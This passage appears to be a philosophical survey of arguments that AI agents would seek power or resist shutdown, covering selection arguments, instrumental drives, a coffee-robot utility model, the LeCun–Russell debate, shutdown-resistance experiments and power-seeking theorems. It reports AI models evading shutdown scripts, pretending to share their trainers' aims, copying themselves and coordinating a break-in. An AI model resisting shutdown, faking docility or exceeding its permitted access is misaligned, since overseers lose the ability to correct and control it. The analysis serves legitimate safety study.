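The third premise of the evolutionary argument is that natural selection did not shape AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection already shapes AI or soon will. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. Web browsers meet all three, and Internet Explorer died out while Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology. AI systems also meet them, because companies make many different models, build new ones from old ones, and imitate whatever sells.

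Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, whether or not any lion understood why. Hendrycks expects something similar among AI agents working for competing companies. Some will have the rule "never break the law", and others a looser rule, such as "don't get caught breaking the law". The agents with the looser rule have more options and will sometimes do better.

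A small advantage of this kind can add up. Suppose one AI agent in a hundred has the loose rule. With each new round of products, the number of strict agents in use grows by 20 per cent, and the number of loose ones by 50 per cent. After 21 rounds the loose agents are in the majority, though nobody chose this. Hendrycks therefore thinks it is not enough for some developers to build safe AI, because others will build less scrupulous agents that will win customers. He accepts that unusually strong coordination between companies and countries could prevent this.

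He uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at human expense, whatever the AI intends, so he often counts an AI that takes over someone's job as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, even applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. By this standard, the first spreadsheets were also selfish, because they took over work from bookkeepers. Competition may well favour AI that is selfish in this broad sense, but that doesn't show that it favours AI that seeks control over people. The example of the loose rule is more convincing, because an agent whose only limit is getting caught has a reason to weaken whoever might catch it.

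Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They point out that dog breeding does too, and that breeders have made most dogs gentler than wolves by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from mating. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defends natural selection in this minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, where no intelligent chooser is involved. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI is domesticated in that sense, since people decide which models to build, release and withdraw.

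The outcome in the example above depends on why the loose agents spread. If customers dropped every agent that broke the law, so that the number of loose agents grew by only 10 per cent a round, the loose agents' share would shrink towards zero. Boudry (2025) thinks ordinary competition can work like this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

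Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated does not mean safe. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The airline comparison also has a problem, because everyone hears about a plane crash, but customers can reject agents that break the law only if they find out. Where they often don't, their choices favour agents that are good at hiding it.

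In *Evolvable AI*, the biologist Viktor Müller and his colleagues Steels and Szathmáry raise a similar objection. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think that even breeding could go wrong. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which made the animals no harder to control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what allows humans to control other animals. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and these now far outplay any grandmaster without being any harder to control. This is good evidence that ability alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, but weak evidence about agents that can write software and spend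 money, because a chess program can't win more games by interfering with the people who run it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says dog breeders were in the same position for thousands of years, since they knew nothing about genes. But a dog doesn't know it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich do consider an AI that understands how people select it and pretends to be docile. They object that it would already have to be selfish to want to pretend, so pretence can't explain how selfishness began. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selfishness to build up gradually over many generations. However, an AI might have another reason to pretend, such as an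 assigned goal it could not achieve if people retrained it. Boudry and Friederich set that possibility aside as a separate argument.

Both sides agree that if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without human control, they would be subject to blind selection. Every incomplete attempt to wipe them out would favour those best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because predators rarely kill off all their prey. He admits that humans were an exception when they exterminated several species of large animal towards the end of the last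 ice age. But he replies that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have tame AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. His reply depends on the tame systems staying under human control.

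## Domination as a means to other goals

People who don't especially enjoy power can still spend their lives pursuing it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes attributed to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power". He wrote that a man might be content with moderate power but can't be sure of keeping what he has unless he gets more. For example, a farmer who wants only her own field may buy the land upstream because whoever owns it could divert her water, and then she has a larger farm to protect. Hobbes's own example is kings, who have the most power and still try to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

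Fear is a second reason to seek dominance. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes names three main causes of quarrel: competition for the same goods, "diffidence" (distrust), and glory. Only glory looks much like a dominance drive, but distrust can make anyone aggressive. Where no government protects people, a man with a planted field can expect others to come and take it, and he can't tell in advance who they will be. Hobbes thinks the man's most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as he can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to endanger him. Even a few people who conquer for pleasure can give everyone else a reason to dominate, because those who would happily stay within modest limits can't survive for long by defence alone.

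Hobbes assumes that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others, so everyone is both dangerous and in danger. This might not hold for a superintelligent AI. Once it had grown too strong for people to threaten, distrust would give it no reason to attack them, though it might still compete with them for land or energy. The danger would be greater earlier, while people could still shut it down but it expected to be out of their reach soon. Both sides would then have Hobbes's reason to act first. Hobbes's remedy is a common power that keeps everyone in awe, which would help only if it were stronger than the AI.

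### Survival, goals, skill and resources

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do great harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 lecture, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, it will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro and Bostrom agree on most of the instrumental goals such an agent would have, but Bostrom says more about when an agent would not have them.

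Survival is the simplest goal that serves other goals. A robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this reasoning, though some adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him. Bostrom applies the reasoning to goals that extend some way into the future, because an agent has no reason to survive once it has nothing left to do.

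An agent also has a reason to keep its present goals, because if it wants something else tomorrow it will stop working for what it wants today. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to want to burn books. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals matters even more than survival. An AI that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy if another carries on with the same goal.

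But an agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. An agent that nobody trusts might decide to value promise-keeping for its own sake, and let others verify the change, so that it could make better deals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar example, in which an agent adopts a desire for revenge and makes this known to deter attackers. People sometimes let their goals change too. Bostrom mentions couples who decide to have a child, even if they don't much like children now, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake.

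Self-improvement helps an agent achieve nearly any goal, because better decisions make success more likely. Omohundro points out that an agent that makes its own algorithms more efficient benefits from then on, and he expects it to treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the improved version. Bostrom makes a more limited claim, because thinking takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. An agent may also stop needing intelligence it already has. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects the motive to be very strong in one special case, where an agent has nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. He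 makes a similar argument about better technology, which lets an agent get more from the same materials but takes resources to develop.

The remaining goal is to acquire resources, meaning space, time, energy and matter. Bostrom grants that people accumulate far more than they need largely to gain status, mates and friends. But he thinks we shouldn't expect an AI without such social concerns to stop early, because an agent with advanced technology could turn raw materials into almost anything it valued, including backup copies of itself and stronger defences. Even if it cared only about one small region of space, it could use the rest of the universe to protect that region. He adds that agents that can't gather resources easily, or that have rivals as powerful as themselves, may not find expansion worthwhile.

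These goals lead towards domination, even though none of them is to rule people, because people own most of the resources, can shut an AI down and can change its goals. An agent that made itself completely safe from such interference would have unchecked power over people, even if it never gave them an order.

How likely all this is depends on how one reads Omohundro's claim. *AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weak one. The strong claim is harder to defend, though other researchers have since tried to support it with formal proofs. Omohundro's drives are only tendencies, so the likelihood also depends on how hard they are to counteract.

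### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot shows what counteracting them would involve. In Scientific American, he calls the robot's self-preservation a "logical consequence" of having a task to finish.

Give the robot a utility of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and that it could first disable this person at a cost of 0.01 in time and effort. If it leaves the person alone, its expected utility is

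0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

If it disables the person, it is certain to deliver the coffee and gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. So it disables the person, without anger or ambition, to remove a one-in-twenty chance of failure.

Designers could reverse this choice by giving the robot a penalty above 0.04 for harming people. The robot's choice could also change if other people might retaliate by destroying it before it delivers the coffee.

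| | Disable the person | Leave the person alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is all that matters | 0.99 | 0.95 | Disable |
| Penalty of 0.05 for harm | 0.94 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| 10% chance of fatal retaliation | 0.89 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| 1% chance of fatal retaliation | 0.98 | 0.95 | Disable |

In general, the robot disables the person whenever

s > c + h + r,

where s is the chance of shutdown, c the cost of disabling the person, h the penalty for harm and r the chance of fatal retaliation.

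Deterrence weakens as the robot becomes more capable. A clumsy robot might face a 10 per cent chance of retaliation and therefore not attack. If it learns to hide what it has done, or to disable the people who would retaliate, the chance might fall to 1 per cent, and it would attack. As with the bookkeeper, only its skill has changed. Greater skill will probably also make it easier to disable the person.

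The penalty for harm doesn't shrink in this way, because it is part of what the robot wants. But it has to be large enough for what is at stake. If the delivery were worth 100 instead of 1, a 5 per cent risk of failure would reduce its expected value by 5. A penalty of 0.05 would then be too small to prevent the harm, and would have to be about a hundred times larger. So a safeguard that works in small tests might fail in a more important job, even if the robot is no cleverer and its values haven't changed.

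The coffee robot disables one person, which is far from ruling people in general. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that survival is useful to this robot only until it has fetched the coffee. The paper's greater concern is agents with broad goals, which would have reasons to gain resources and influence on a much larger scale and for much longer. That includes winning over other agents by manipulating them or forming coalitions with them.

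### LeCun's five replies

Russell used the coffee robot in the 2019 exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. He described it as a toy mathematical model in which disabling the human costs nothing, so that any chance of shutdown, however small, is enough. When Bengio asked LeCun for his response, LeCun gave five:

1. The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
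2. Only an unbelievably stupid designer would give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Any competent designer would include a way to add new terms to the objective if the machine behaved badly.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
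5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun is right that finishing a task removes the motive, but the robot may still disable someone before it finishes. Many of the jobs people would most like to hand over, such as running a company or defending a computer network, never finish. Even a limited goal may not have a clear end. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them, since there is always a tiny chance of a mistake. Each recount adds less than the one before, so a small penalty for using resources would stop the agent, but someone has to remember to include that penalty.

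The arithmetic behind the case for safeguards is correct, because a large enough penalty for harm does stop the coffee robot. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a human life. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many such caveats to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right. Russell thought that objectives usually have something missing. His examples were Facebook's abandoned measure of clicks, a Google photo-labelling system built to minimise total errors, and oil companies, built to maximise profit. Such a photo system treats a racist insult as no worse than any other error. LeCun's reply therefore assumes that designers can foresee what matters well enough to prevent a disaster.

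If they can't, they can try to correct the machine afterwards. LeCun expected this to be much easier than correcting people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while we can shape people's behaviour only from outside, through education and law. But an agent that understands what its engineers are doing has a reason to protect its goals from them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes how an AI that plans far enough ahead might behave as its trainers wish throughout training, so that they leave its goals alone, and pursue those goals afterwards. Correction therefore answers Russell's argument only if the designers have already made an agent that accepts correction, which itself requires giving it the right goals.

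Physical vulnerability is a better answer, because it doesn't require the machine to have good goals. Zador, who developed the idea, wrote that a robot that is not omnipotent takes a considerable risk if it kills people, because others will retaliate or build "protector robots" at least as well armed. Russell answered that he had only described what was optimal in his own model, and that changing the model didn't make him wrong, any more than replacing a 2 with a 3 would disprove that 2 + 2 = 4. He was right that the robot needs no dominance drive, but a toy model can't settle what a robot would do in a world full of armed and angry people, as Zador said. Still, retaliation protects people only while the robot has a serious chance of suffering it, and a program with copies in several countries is harder to attack than a single robot. LeCun's virus example is a poor guide here too, since people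 used their intelligence to wipe out smallpox.

Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have many alternatives to killing, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He saw this as a way for the robot to survive without hurting anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. On Pettit's account of domination, people would still be at the mercy of such a robot because they could no longer stop it.

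The proposal for defensive machines assumes the most about goals, because it needs the defenders to have good goals even if the machines they defend against have bad ones. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defenders might also have faulty goals, and would already have weapons. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than an army, with authority only over AI systems, but this describes only what their designers would intend. It is also doubtful that a specialised machine would always beat a general one. Specialised machines do win at chess, where the rules limit what either side can do, but a defender against a general AI would have to be ready for fraud, hacking, blackmail and anything else the AI might try.

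### What remained in dispute

By the end of the exchange, LeCun had listed several points he thought everyone might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train a machine's behaviour through ordinary interaction, much as parents teach children. He still denied that there was a high risk of people accidentally building a machine with a bad objective, no way to change it and enough power to threaten humanity. Existential threats, he wrote, have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since people created corporations to make profits and nobody meant the fossil fuel industry to endanger the planet.

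Bengio had traced the dispute to the gap between a machine's goals and people's. He later added that more capable agents can exploit such gaps more easily, and that mistakes do more harm as agents gain power, which leaves less time to notice and respond. LeCun's approach of fixing problems as they emerge has worked well for cars and aeroplanes, but it is riskier with an agent that could prevent people from correcting its first serious mistake. Bengio also feared that somebody might release a dangerous AI out of greed, which better objectives would not prevent.

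Russell didn't think designers would ever work out the complete objective in advance. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. This would change the coffee robot's arithmetic. Suppose it believes that anyone who reaches for its switch has a good reason nine times out of ten, perhaps because a child is about to run into its path, and that delivering the coffee in those cases is worth −1. Once somebody reaches for the switch, carrying on is worth

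0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8,

while stopping is worth 0. Disabling the person beforehand is then worth

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.8) − 0.01 = 0.90,

and the robot does better to leave the person alone, for 0.95.

This solution is elegant because the robot values the off switch as a source of information. But it only works if the robot cares about the child and thinks people are good judges of when to stop it. A much more intelligent robot might trust their judgement less. If it believed that people had a good reason to stop it only one time in ten, disabling them would be worth 0.98, and the original problem would return.

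### Models without a written objective

In 2019 both sides mostly pictured designers who write down an objective and a machine that pursues it. Developers of today's language models instead first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust it in stages with example answers, comparisons between answers and rewards for success. The training uses mathematical objectives, but nobody writes out an objective for the finished model to pursue. LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which is no longer true. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their break-in at Hugging Face over several days.

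This kind of training may give a model many goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the usual scenarios assume a single overriding goal, whereas humans have many different values and have to compromise between them. Language models learn from texts that express a similar variety. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all of them together, if the others include respect for what people want. His dog would like to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A robot could likewise want to deliver coffee unless somebody tells it to stop.

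A model trained on human writing may therefore have something like the penalty for harm without anyone having written it in, which is an advantage over the coffee robot. However, human writing is also full of ambition, revenge and conquest, so a model could pick up something like the dominance drive that LeCun expects machines to lack. Having many goals also doesn't make resources less useful. LeCun's proposal to add safeguard terms becomes harder to carry out too, because the model has no explicit penalty that an engineer can raise from 0.03 to 0.05. Developers have to train the model and then infer from its behaviour how strongly it avoids doing harm.

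Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied how such behaviour changes during training. They gave 76 test tasks to copies of a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at sixteen points in its later training. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning associated with behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying or pretending to share the makers' aims. The rate of such reasoning was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38 per cent after it had learned from comparisons between answers. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The rate reached 46 per cent early in this stage and fell to 12 per cent by the end.

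So rewarding a model for success did not steadily make it more inclined towards these instrumental goals. The exact figures are uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent near the peak. The test measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. Maths problems also give a model little reason to seek control over other people, because such control hardly ever helps solve them.

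An experiment that Thorstad discusses comes closer to the coffee robot. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, which newer ones have since replaced, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that such behaviour comes from pursuing a goal with the right tools and an awareness of the situation, much as Russell said it would, and not from a survival instinct.

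A plain instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to zero in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent in its o3, but only to 72 per cent in xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad reasonably concludes that the models mostly lacked clear directions, and he notes that nothing harmful would have happened if they had carried on. The results support LeCun's view that designers can outweigh an instrumental goal by asking for something else. But the testers knew which instruction to add because the models had resisted openly.

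## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

The coffee robot is one agent with one goal, so it can't show how agents in general would behave. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with most goals would seek power. Thorstad asks which of his three claims these proofs support: that power would be useful, that agents will pursue it, or that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

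Each of these claims needs its own argument. Money is useful to Thorstad, and he works for a salary to get a modest amount of it, but he would not rob a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Gallow adds that pursuing something useful has drawbacks. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to make that much, because he would rather have the time. Some people have answered that the drawbacks of pursuing wealth and power would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already guessing at the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because the risk of prison is one drawback of robbing a bank, and a cleverer robber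 runs less of that risk, whatever she wants.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Most later proofs build on the one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and his colleagues wanted to find out whether the fear of power-seeking AI comes only from imagining machines as people, as LeCun, Zador and Pinker suspect.

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's surroundings as a set of states, and its actions as moves from one state to another. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A reward that arrives one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward after discounting. They use an agent with an optimal policy as a simple stand-in for a highly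 intelligent one.

The main example works like a hallway with three exits. One exit leads to a shutdown state, where the agent stays forever. The other two lead to rooms that the agent can't leave. The room on the right has two places, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The room on the left has a bench and a ledge, but the agent can stay only on the bench. If it steps onto the ledge, it has to return to the bench at the next step.

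The best exit depends on the rewards. An agent that gets by far its highest reward from being off should shut itself down. To find out what holds for *most* rewards, Turner and colleagues relabel them, keeping the same list of rewards but assigning them to the states in a different order. Suppose the shutdown state and the four places in the rooms have rewards of 10, 6, 4, 1 and 0, in some order, and the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. The rewards can be assigned in 120 ways.

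| Exit | Best long-run average | Number of deals in which this exit is best |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | The higher of the two rewards | 56 |
| Left room | The bench's reward, or the average of bench and ledge if that is higher | 36 |
| Shutdown | The single reward there | 28 |

The agent keeps running in 92 of the 120 cases. Other rewards would give different numbers, but Turner and colleagues prove that for any rewards and discount rate, at least as many relabellings favour the right room as the left, and at least as many favour the left room as shutdown.

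This happens because the right room contains a copy of the left one. If you rename the places, the agent can do everything on the right it could do on the left, and it can also stay in the second place. Each room also contains a copy of the shutdown state, because the agent can sit still in either room. So for every assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set of options, there is a matching assignment that favours the larger set.

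Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself. They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction turns a total into an amount per step, and the average runs over all the rewards the agent might turn out to have.

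If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one draw. A place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The bench in the left room has a power of about 0.58 for a patient agent, because when the ledge has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. These numbers depend on the range of goals one averages over. Turner and colleagues point out that if the agent were certain to be rewarded only for shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power.

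The proof answers LeCun, Zador and Pinker on one point, since most of these agents avoid shutdown even though none has a survival instinct or a dominance drive. But the hallway contains nobody else, so having power there doesn't mean having power over anyone.

Real AI systems don't follow optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result doesn't require optimality. Its example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four. The same pattern holds for any "retargetable" way of making decisions, which roughly means one where swapping the settings can turn a choice of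 death into a choice of fruit. A Pac-Man who ran into the ghost whatever his settings would not be retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that AI training will become more retargetable as it improves, because a useful training method is one that developers can apply to many different tasks. But their result is general enough to cover a Pac-Man who picks an outcome at random. He survives two times in three because he stays alive in two of the three outcomes. This fits their definition of a tendency to seek power, but it shows how much the result depends on counting outcomes.

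### Thorstad's objections and the Dreamland problem

Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is far from disempowering humanity. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they offer little argument for this. Thorstad adds that an agent with power in their sense is only well placed to get what it wants, which might be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. These are fair criticisms of anyone who cites the theorem as proof of a coming catastrophe. But avoiding shutdown is closer to disempowering humanity than it looks, because an agent that nobody can switch off has escaped one of the main checks on it, and Pettit would count that as a step towards domination.

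Thorstad's most original objection is that the problem would be easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can also stay put in any of them, each has a power of 9/10, the average of the best of nine random draws. The right-hand room's power is only 2/3. Dreamland also contains copies of both rooms, so the theorem implies that most relabellings of the rewards favour Dreamland. We should expect agents to enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning that led us to expect them to avoid shutdown.

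Turner and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but then AI that avoids shutdown is hardly a lasting threat, since designers can solve the problem by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that any sophisticated agent would not be fooled, because the states of counting sheep are so similar that it would value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply. But if splitting a state into many doesn't change what an agent does, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

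A defender of the theorem might say that we should count only differences an agent could care about, and that a running agent can affect far more of those than a sleeping one. For example, a running agent can deliver coffee, make profits or cure diseases. That seems right for most goals people would give an AI, but it assumes that the agent's goals are about the outside world. Much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need no assumptions about goals.

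His remaining objection is that agents act on the values they have, whatever they would do with other values. An agent that assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each place on the left and 1 to each place on the right will shut itself down. If you swap the value of shutdown with that of any place in either room, a patient agent will keep running. But that makes the original values lucky for us only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped ones.

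Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because he didn't get his values at random, and adding more crimes to the list would not have made him more likely to commit one. The comparison is persuasive about people, since nearly all of them learn not to commit such crimes as they grow up. Whether it applies to AI depends on how training gives an AI its goals, and the model doesn't include training.

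### Desires drawn at random

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has designed the AI's desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. For every way the world could go, which he calls a "world" for short, there is a number for how well that world would satisfy Sia. He makes three assumptions about these numbers:

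- On average, we expect Sia to like every world equally.
- Its liking for a world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.
- Knowing how much it likes one world doesn't tell us how much it likes any other.

He then asks how likely each available act is to have the highest expected utility. If Sia has only two acts to choose from, the probability is one half for each, whatever the acts are. Even if the choice were between calculating more digits of pi and turning humanity into raw materials, random desires would be equally likely to favour either.

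With three or more acts, the chances can differ. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, and another could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Sia might love or hate the certain outcome. The value of the uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. To beat several rivals, an act needs an unusually high value, so the certain act wins more often (and also comes last more often). If Sia's likings follow a bell curve, their spread for an act is proportional to

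√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. This comes to 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the four-way gamble.

The effect can be small. In Gallow's example of three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Sia chooses them about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time. Between any two of them, Sia would still be equally likely to prefer either. Gallow also proves that no act in a choice of three can have less than a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. It is far from clear that attacking humanity leaves less to chance than living alongside it, because people might respond unpredictably. Even if it did, an attack could be more likely for that reason and still be unlikely. Similarly, Gallow says, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

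Gallow finds some support for Bostrom's claim that an agent will try to keep its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires to ones that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two worlds it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third world, where it has new desires and chooses *a*. If the values Sia now assigns to the three worlds are all drawn in the same way, there is a two-in-three chance that the best world is one where it keeps its desires. He expects this to happen in many decisions, but not all.

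If Sia's desires are random, it is also more likely to make choices that leave it with more choices later. In a game that offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one, the first day's prize is the one Sia wants most only one time in ten, so it will very probably wait.

Gallow shows that this bias can favour risking death over staying safe, even though it resembles a desire for power or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing opens up many more possible futures than stopping does, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play. The bias is stronger if Sia fixes its whole plan at the start than if it decides afresh each time. The example works because random desires give Sia no special aversion to death. An agent with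 a job to finish would have a strong reason to stop, since playing carries a one-in-six chance of leaving the job unfinished. This supports Gallow's larger point that we have to know something about an agent's desires before we can say what it will do.

### When one option gives more power than another

Tarsney also assumes an agent has random goals, but he compares the positions the agent could put itself in. He calls a set of probabilities for the final outcomes a lottery, and says an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent cares which outcome it gets, but it is equally likely to favour any of them.

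A traveller might go to London, Paris or Rome. A ticket valid for all three cities gives her more power than one valid only for London and Paris. If Rome is her favourite, she will choose the bigger ticket. Otherwise either ticket will do, and she can toss a coin. If each city is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the bigger ticket two times in three. Now suppose one travel agency gets people to the city they ask for half the time, and another does so 80 per cent of the time. Both otherwise send them to one of the other two cities at random. Everyone who cares where they end up will choose the second agency. A ticket for London or Paris is harder to compare with a ticket for Rome alone, because neither covers what the other does. But if we swapped London and Rome on the single ticket only, the double ticket would cover its destination.

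Tarsney has four definitions of power, which correspond to these ways of comparing positions, and he proves a different result for each.

| Definition | The stronger position | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and others too | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |
| Interiority | Extends the weaker one's range in every direction | Is practically certain to choose it |
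| Relabelled inclusion | Includes the weaker one's range after some outcomes swap names | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Relabelled interiority | Extends the weaker one's range in every direction after such a swap | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |

Relabelled inclusion gives the weakest result because extra options aren't always worth having. In Tarsney's example, one path leads to a single lottery that gives outcome A the best chance. The other path offers two lotteries, but both give outcome B the best chance. An agent takes the path that makes the outcome it prefers more likely, so it chooses each path half the time.

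These results cover some of the goals on Bostrom's list. Survival widens the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, because a destroyed agent can't affect anything, while a living one could usually get much the same result by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks that range, because an agent can always ignore it. Money and energy help with almost everything. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised, since real choices nearly always give up some possibilities to gain others. But his results do more than settle ties, because they imply that an agent that stands to gain power in every direction will accept a small enough risk to get it.

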